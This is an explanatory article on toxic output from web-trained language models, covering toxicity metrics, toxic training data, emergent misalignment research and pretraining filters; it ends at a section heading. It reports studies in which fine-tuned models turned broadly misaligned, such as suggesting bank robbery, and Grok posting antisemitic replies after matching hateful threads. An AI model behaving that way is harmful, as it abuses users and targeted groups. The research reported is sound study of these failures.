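# Toxic output from language models trained on web-scraped text: how it arises, how it is reduced, and who is responsible

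## What is toxic output and how is it measured?

Toxic output is rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit text that a language model writes. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies and universities train these models on huge collections of text, most of it copied from the public web, which contains a lot of abuse. The models reproduce some of that language, occasionally in reply to a harmless request. Researchers have been measuring how often this happens since about 2020, and most have used Google's Perspective API, an automatic tool that closes on 31 December 2026. The accuracy of many published figures therefore depends on the accuracy of that tool.

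### From web pages to an assistant

Models work on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one, appends it and repeats the step. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

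p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the texts in the collection. The formula has no term for politeness, so if an insult often follows a certain opening in the collection, a model that predicts well has to give that insult a fairly high probability. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a civil sentence one time and a toxic one the next. The standard tests therefore sample each prompt repeatedly.

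Much of the training text comes from web crawls. The best known is run by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on a mix of Common Crawl, books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Developers then use post-training, which is further training on chosen examples or on people's preferences between answers, to turn the base model into an assistant that responds to requests.

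A finished system involves three parties. The developer trains and releases the model. The deployer, such as a bank that adds a chatbot to its website, puts the model into a product. The user types the prompt and may publish the output. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### What counts as toxic

Most of the research borrows its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object to the part about leaving, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Toxic posts therefore keep at least some readers there longer.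 Under Jigsaw's definition, toxicity depends partly on the reader, but Perspective treats it as a property of the text.

Toxicity is often confused with two other kinds of harmful output, false statements about people and help with dangerous acts, such as clear and friendly instructions for making a poison. If a chatbot politely asserts that a named teacher has a conviction for theft, the teacher may have a claim for defamation, but the toxicity score would probably stay near zero. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a summary of joint work with Carnegie Mellon University, compares Perspective with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. Their scores correlate, but Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse and hate speech, while Llama Guard detected subtler problems, such as a link to an inappropriate website. Ai2 concluded that toxicity and safety are related but need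 separate remedies. A low toxicity score is therefore not evidence that a model is truthful or that it declines to help with violence.

### The Perspective score

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help newspapers and platforms moderate reader comments. A program sends it a piece of text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The program can also request scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack, severe toxicity and sexually explicit language. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

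Perspective's toxicity score is based on people's judgements. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw had labelled under Perspective's published guidelines. Raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and by those labels 8% of the comments were toxic. Between three and ten raters judged each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, and a model that learns from such data can turn seven "toxic" votes out of ten into a predicted likelihood of 70%. Perspective's documentation, quoted by a user in a question on GitHub, explains the score the same way, saying that 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic.

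Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test collection that was half toxic and half not, and hardly any real body of text has that balance. If a score of 0.8 is exactly right in the half-and-half collection, toxic comments outnumber harmless ones four to one at that score. In a collection where only 8% of comments are toxic, and where each kind of comment is otherwise the same, the odds at that score fall to about one to three, a probability of roughly 26%. Correcting for this doesn't change how texts rank, but it does mean that a score above 0.5 can't be read as "more likely toxic than not" in every body of text.

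The labels also don't match Jigsaw's public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the rating instructions required only one of the two. Ratings also depend on who gives them, and averaging across raters hides these differences. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave the same comments to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they rated comments about those groups. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ people and people who had suffered harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

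As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with migration. It stopped taking new requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. So that some of this work can still be checked, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

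### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, the standard test, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how easily the opening of an ordinary sentence leads a model to write abuse. They took sentences from an open collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and kept 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, about 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. Some 22,000 prompts scored as toxic and 77,000 did not. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored every one.

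Two numbers summarise the result:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. It measures how bad the worst case is.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It measures how often anything toxic turns up.

Gehman and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, as well as CTRL, a model whose users can choose a style such as general web text or Wikipedia.

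| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

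The paper became famous for the results in the right-hand column, which show that every one of these models produced something toxic about half the time when given harmless prompts. Some of the innocent-looking prompts that led all the models to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Even without a prompt, each model passed an expected maximum toxicity of 0.5 within 100 samples.

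But "half the time" means that half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, though readers can easily take it to mean half of all sentences. Suppose that 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, independently and at the same rate for every prompt. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, so about 40% of prompts yield at least one toxic continuation, and the model's toxicity probability is 0.40. If the same 2% came entirely from a few prompts that always produce toxic text, the toxicity probability would be 0.02. By the same calculation, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts implies that on average at least about 2.6% of its continuations are toxic, and more if they are concentrated on certain prompts.

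The number of samples matters just as much. If each sample has a 2% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability, meaning the chance that at least one sample is toxic, is about 10% for five samples, 18% for ten and 40% for 25. Later studies have used different numbers of samples, so their figures can't be compared unless someone recomputes them for the same number.

The average rate of toxic output is closer to what a person reading one answer experiences, but the worst case is hard to dismiss for a company that serves millions of answers. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a large model of that name, makes this point about autocomplete-style applications, where even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem.

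### What the scores miss

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% to support the 0.5 threshold, but the 80% is the relevant figure for model output. Disagreement on 20% of texts is large when the rate being measured is a few per cent.

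Some of these errors arise because Perspective responds strongly to particular words, including swearing, slurs and even the names of groups that are often attacked. It has scored harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that it also tends to miss implicit hate, which readers recognise only from background knowledge. A model that learns to avoid rude words will therefore do better on the test whether or not it has stopped demeaning people.

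Perspective also scores a text without the conversation around it. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of raters saw comments alone and another saw them with the parent comment and the discussion title. Context made some comments seem more toxic and others less, so the overall share of toxic comments can stay much the same while individual verdicts change. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) repeats the comparison on 10,000 comments. In a third study, *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), raters judged tweets twice, three months apart, the second time with up to five earlier tweets in view. Closer analysis found that the context had helped in 55% of the cases examined and made no particular difference in 31%, while in the remaining 14% the label was arbitrary either way. For a chatbot, the missing context is the user's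 request, so a slur in a translation the user asked for gets the same score as a slur aimed at the user.

Tests that use 20-token continuations also cover only about one line of text, while assistants write paragraphs. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested models with prompts of about 400 tokens, cut from whole documents, and allowed continuations of up to 512 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, had higher average toxicity scores on this test than on the older datasets. However, Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Four hundred tokens of English is roughly 1,600 characters, so if the limit applied to this study, more than two thirds of a typical English prompt was left out of its score.

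PolygloToxicityPrompts was designed mainly to measure toxicity in languages other than English. Jain and colleagues searched more than 100 million web documents and assembled 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. They ran 62 models on a sample of these, generating ten continuations per prompt, and reported average toxicity, the mean of all scores. The three multilingual models they compared scored lowest in Russian and Dutch and highest in Hindi and Czech. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 0.197 for the languages with the most available text, 0.207 for the middle group and 0.216 for those with the least. Its average toxicity therefore rose only slightly as available text decreased, and its toxicity probability did not follow the same order (0.264, 0.287, 0.271).

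It is hard to tell how much of the gap between languages comes from the models and how much from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a Hindi term of abuse scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, and another study in which German text scored as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jain and colleagues also found so little toxic web text in nine of the languages, including Czech and Dutch, that they added about 70,000 machine-translated prompts. The difference between base models and assistants is far bigger than the gap between languages. Pythia, a family of base models, averaged 0.33, while the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 averaged 0.08.

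Perspective's scores for the same text also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained it periodically, often without telling anyone. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score as toxic. The toxic fraction for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell by less than two percentage points, from 0.107 to 0.090, yet the model rose from 35th place to 23rd, which suggests that ranks in the middle of the table never meant much. Drift is more troubling for anyone comparing detoxification methods. The expected maximum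 toxicity of one method, only months old, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. A new method could therefore look better than an older one only because its outputs were scored more recently.

### What takes its place

Many researchers now use language models to score toxicity, which introduces different errors. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 1.25 million news comments using the same four-option question as the Civil Comments raters. Among comments that the human raters had found harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a related word at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku marked "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". All seven language models in the study showed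 this bias. Assistants say "you" constantly, so the bias could have badly distorted toxicity scores for chatbots, but Yue did not find it when Haiku labelled chatbot dialogues.

Hartmann and colleagues see no ready replacement for Perspective among conventional classifiers either. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and therefore reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. They recommend using human labels where possible, and otherwise open models with a recorded version.

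Research on base models still uses the 2020 test. Saglam and Kalogerias have models such as Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B write 20-token continuations and score them with Perspective, but they draw three samples per prompt and rescore every competing method because Perspective's scores drift. The test suits assistants less well because its prompts are unfinished sentences, while people mostly give assistants requests.

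For assistants, developers report such tests in a system card, which describes a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 groups the relevant tests under usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. Its main measures are the harmless response rate (the share of harmful requests that the model handles acceptably) and the over-refusal rate (the share of innocent requests that it turns down). On both, Opus 5 scored about the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with a high harmless response rate and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 and described the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

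These rates cannot be converted into the older metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is based on the most toxic of 25 continuations of a sentence that makes no request. The harmless response rate is based on responses to harmful requests, and it depends on the developer's own policy and choice of requests. The harmless response rate and the rate of refusing innocent requests both miss toxicity that nobody asked for, which is the problem that started the research in 2020. For example, an assistant that insults someone who asked for a recipe has neither complied with a harmful request nor refused an innocent one.

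## How does toxic web text become toxic output?

Microsoft researchers classified 2% to 4% of the pages in three widely used collections of training text as toxic. Forums such as Reddit supply some of the text directly. Whether a model writes something toxic depends heavily on the text it is given, which may include the user's prompt, the deployer's instructions and posts that the system looks up while answering.

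### How much of the training text is toxic

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the pages into three classes. Toxic pages promote or commit a harm, for example by calling for violence against an ethnic group. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, as a history of race riots or an article on suicide prevention does. All other pages count as safe. The topical class matters because a filter that looks only for offensive words would remove many of these pages along with the toxic ones.

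| Collection | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual | Illegal activities | Self-harm | All toxic pages | All topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

The five harm columns give shares of toxic pages, and a page can count in more than one column. "Toxic" here covers much more than rude or hateful language: ideological harm includes health misinformation and political radicalisation, and illegal activities include fraud and drug dealing. If only hate, violence and sexual material are counted, the toxic share is at most 2.4% in Common Crawl, 0.8% in C4 and 1.2% in FineWeb.

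The figures for hate are rough. Mendu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against 491 pages that two experts had judged. When GPT-4o called a page toxic for hate or violence, it was right 73% of the time, and it found 61% of the pages the experts had put in that class. Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors to news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. FineWeb had about 15 trillion tokens when it came out in 2024, so if 0.3% of its pages were hateful and of average length, they would still amount to around 45 billion tokens.

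### How forum text gets into the data

Reddit influenced early models mostly indirectly, through the pages its users linked to. OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from these pages. OpenWebText, an open imitation, kept only links in posts with a Reddit score of at least 3, treating votes as a readily available sign of quality. Gehman and colleagues ran both collections through Perspective and found that 4.3% of WebText documents and 2.1% of OpenWebText documents were toxic. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive subreddits (Reddit communities).

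They also found that at least 3% of OpenWebText, or 212,000 documents, came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit has banned or quarantined (restricted to people who ask for access). GPT-2's own training set included at least 40,000 pages shared on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned r/WhiteRights. Many of the linked pages were news articles, which Reddit users had selected but not written.

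Other collections contain Reddit posts themselves. Reddit makes up 2.9% of the tokens in version 1.6 of Dolma, an open training set from Ai2, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). For a later model, Ai2 turned Reddit text into synthetic questions and answers. These made up 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens in a training stage that follows pretraining, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on that model.

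Comment sections on ordinary websites are a smaller source. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, about 72% of comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text. Only 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments then passed Ai2's language and quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates imply that fewer than two in a thousand crawled pages would reach the training set with their comments attached.

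Reddit also sells access to its posts. It signed agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024. The OpenAI agreement covers new posts as they appear, so a model can receive the same thread during training or while answering a question. Archives of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse, circulate among researchers, and in 2022 a YouTuber used one to train a model called GPT-4chan. The leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much 4chan text their models were trained on.

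### Imitating the prompt

A base model continues a text in the manner in which it began. One simplified way to describe this is to divide the training text into kinds, such as news, recipes and abusive threads, and number them k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probability of the next word is then a weighted sum:

p(next word | prompt) = Σₖ p(kind k | prompt) × p(next word | prompt, kind k)

A model that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it did this calculation, though it doesn't do so explicitly. Suppose that 3% of the text is toxic and that a certain slur is 50 times as common in toxic text as in other text. Before the slur appears, the odds that the text is toxic are 3 to 97. Afterwards they are 150 to 97, a probability of about 61%, and the model's predictions shift towards the words that usually follow the slur in toxic text.

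Mendu and colleagues measured this effect with a test called HAVOC. They took 10,376 snippets from the pages in their audit and used a language model to cut each one at the point where the rest was most likely to turn toxic. Six base models then generated the next 200 tokens. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They always chose the most likely token, so each model produced one continuation per prompt, compared with 25 in RealToxicityPrompts.

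On average, 26.7% of the outputs were toxic. The rate was 76% when the opening was toxic and 12% when it was safe or topical, which implies that about 23% of the openings were toxic. A different mix of openings could have produced an average anywhere between 12% and 76%. The 76% is also somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together and could label the pair toxic based on the opening alone.

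HAVOC also uses the wide definition of toxicity. In one example, the opening was that microwave manufacturers want to tell a positive story about their product. A Gemma model added that the manufacturers are not interested in examining the negative effects on food and health, and GPT-4o labelled this continuation as toxic. Hate and violence accounted for 3.7% of all outputs and sexual content for 8.0%. All six models were base models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would produce toxic output.

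Gehman and colleagues showed that the training text, as well as the prompt, affects how toxic a model's output is. They trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77. When they instead trained it further on non-toxic documents, the probability fell to 0.23.

### Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

An inoffensive prompt can make toxic output more likely if it is somewhat more common in toxic text than elsewhere. This may be why the models in RealToxicityPrompts so often produced toxic text after an opening quotation mark. If such an opening were three times as common in toxic text as elsewhere, the 3% in the earlier example would become about 8%.

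Random sampling can produce a rude word even when one is unlikely. That word then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. It makes further toxic text more likely, just as it would if the user had typed it, and can change the tone of everything that follows.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five models they tested produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher for toxicity. Some of these prompts were toxic and others looked harmless. At least 10% came from unreliable news sites or from pages shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. Even a polite half-sentence from such a page can resemble its source closely enough for a model to continue in the source's style.

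In HAVOC, just under 10% of the safe openings led to toxic output on a single attempt. That is a high rate, but Mendu and colleagues took the openings from pages with harmful or sensitive content and cut them at the riskiest place. A random sentence from the web would probably lead to toxic output much less often.

### Memorised passages

Models can also reproduce passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training data. Repetition matters because the probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives each correct next token in a 100-token passage a probability of 0.5, which is already a good prediction, the chance of producing the passage exactly is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or effectively zero. If repetition has raised each probability to 0.99, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model could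 therefore reproduce almost exactly a rant or false accusation that people have copied across hundreds of sites.

There is less evidence for memorisation than for imitation. Gehman and colleagues suggested memorisation as a reason why GPT-2 still produced some toxic text after further training on clean documents, but they didn't test the idea. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) cites reports from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, who saw Chinese gambling or lottery phrases appear in the middle of programming tasks. Such phrases are common on spam-filled Chinese web pages, so they probably came from the training data, but the reports don't establish that Codex was copying whole passages.

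### Learned characters

Much of the text on the web has a speaker with consistent traits, such as a helpful expert, a sarcastic reviewer or a villain in a piece of fan fiction. A model can predict a villain's next line better if it keeps track of what kind of character is speaking. Researchers found traces of such characters inside models while investigating a strange result about computer code.

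In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained assistants further on examples of code with security holes. The assistants started to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

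Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one area also behaves badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

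To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared the average activity of each feature before and after the bad training, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and picked the 1,000 features that looked most relevant. They then tested these features by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes:

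h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's internal state at a token, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and α sets the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down.

Ten features stood out. Wang and colleagues named the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, usually toxic speech. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the badly trained models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers interpreted the features partly by searching WebText, the collection that OpenAI had built from Reddit links.

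Their explanation is that pretraining gives the model a range of characters, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice strengthens anything that makes bad advice more likely, such as a malicious character, along with that character's other habits. Results from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a numerical score for each answer, support this account. Rewarding wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, although a score contains far too little information to teach a new personality. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

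When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad.

In a follow-up study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million Common Crawl documents for the kinds of web page behind such features in four open models. The features that caused misalignment were most active on fan-site descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic blog and opinion posts about politics. Turning up a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

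But when Vetter and colleagues trained models on the web documents themselves, the models didn't become coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents produced a rate of up to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Similar pairs based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in the same model. So the content of the documents mattered, but only when it was presented as an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the character already exists after pretraining, and that the later training only attaches it to the assistant's role.

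This evidence has weaknesses as an explanation of toxic output. Nobody has removed the villain pages from a pretraining set and checked whether the feature disappears, and the million documents were a stand-in for the models' real training data, which is secret. The studies also measured malicious intent and harmful advice, which only partly overlap with insults and slurs.

Training on social media posts can change a model's scores on personality and safety tests even when the posts aren't especially abusive. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four models further on posts from X (formerly Twitter). They trained one group of models on short, popular posts and a control group on long posts that nobody had liked or shared. On a multiple-choice personality test, Llama 3 8B scored 75.7 out of 100 for psychopathy after the popular posts and 39.7 after the control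 posts. Its risk score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 88.8 after the popular posts and 68.0 after the control posts.

The original Llama model scored only 2.2 for psychopathy, so much of the increase also occurred with the control posts. Almost any further training can weaken an assistant's safety training, so only the gap between the two groups reflects the choice of posts. Xing and colleagues also tried a second definition of junk, based on writing quality, and its effects were smaller and less consistent.

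### Posts read while answering, and the Grok episode

Many assistants now search the web or read a discussion before they reply. The text they read becomes part of the prompt, so a model can imitate an abusive post that was written after its training ended.

The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a change xAI had made the weekend before in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. xAI had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the line on 8 July.

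xAI's own explanation blames different instructions. The company's statement, which an anonymous website reposted in full as *groks instructies*, says that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added a block of old instructions to what Grok received. The company switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, some 16 hours later. Its engineers then ran ablations, which means taking parts of the instructions away to see whether the behaviour stops.

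xAI traced the problem to three lines in Grok's instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) also quotes on his blog. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize consistency with earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly, so it reinforced any hate speech already there. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

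Here the model is again imitating the prompt, but this time the deployer had asked it to. A hateful thread makes hateful replies more likely, and an instruction to match the thread's tone makes them even more likely.

xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is plausible as an account of what changed on 7 July, since the company's other services used Grok models without trouble. But none of the instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, so the content had to come from the posts, from training or from both. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the outcome was unsurprising for a model that first learns from unfiltered online data. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers had probably all contributed.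 xAI's statement gives no results from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

A week later, xAI acknowledged a related fault in its new model, Grok 4, in a post that Willison reproduced. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and used them in its answer.

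## Does removing toxic text before training help?

Removing toxic text before training makes a base model less toxic, but it also makes the model worse at recognising toxic text. The benefit for a finished assistant is less certain. In one experiment on a small model, adding posts from 4chan to the training text led to less toxic output after post-training.

### How a toxicity filter works

A toxicity filter scores each document and removes those that pass a threshold. The simplest filters look for particular words. The creators of C4 used a public list of obscene words and deleted every page that contained any of them. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of ELMOD, a small German model, use the same list but remove a text only if its share of profane words exceeds a limit. A long novel with one swear word can therefore stay in, whereas C4's rule would remove it. Both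 rules remove some harmless pages and miss abuse that uses ordinary words.

A classifier judges the text as a whole. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, sets out the steps:

1. The team took texts with existing labels for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias and violence, and counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of them.
2. For each of nine languages, they assembled equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples.
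3. They used an existing language model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its content, and trained a small neural network to turn those numbers into a toxicity score.
4. They scored the documents in two large web collections and removed the 5% with the highest scores in each language.

As with Perspective, the half-and-half balance probably makes the scores too high for ordinary web pages. Removing a fixed percentage of documents avoids this problem because only their ranking matters. But the filter then removes 5% of a language's documents however much of its text is toxic.

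The Apertus team also exempted code, mathematics and two educational collections, which they regarded as already filtered. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, was the only general collection of English web pages in the first stage of training, so much of the model's English training text seems to have bypassed the toxicity filter.

Some developers combine the two methods. A word list flags suspicious documents with little computation, and a classifier then checks them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a filter for dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity. In the last part of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, because it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

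The share of documents removed can understate how much text is lost. The developers of LilMoo, a Hindi model, set aside 498,892 of 83.6 million documents for toxicity, according to *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026). These made up 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens, because the toxic documents were almost three times as long on average. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes using the same procedure to set aside 2.9 million Portuguese documents. Both projects kept the toxic text as a separate collection for research.

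Filters differ widely in how much they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. One word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin, with a higher share removed for women than for men. Perspective removed only 0.11% to 0.13%.

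### What developers report

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2.

The leading developers' newer documents add little detail about filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions filtering out pornographic and violent content "on a case-by-case basis". Neither gives a threshold for removing content or states how much was removed.

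OpenAI reported in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o that it used its own moderation classifier to filter out hateful and violent material, among other things. However, it found that most of the effective measures came after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context.

Open developers give more detail, and their reports show that filtering for quality removes far more text than filtering for toxicity. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 removed pages whose web addresses contained banned words, about 1% of a pool of 252.6 billion documents. It then filtered for problems such as very short pages and repeated text, and the whole process removed 85% of the pool. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter model, reports that after duplicates were removed, quality rules and classifiers cut the English web text from 47.0 to 6.7 trillion tokens.

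### What filtering does to a base model

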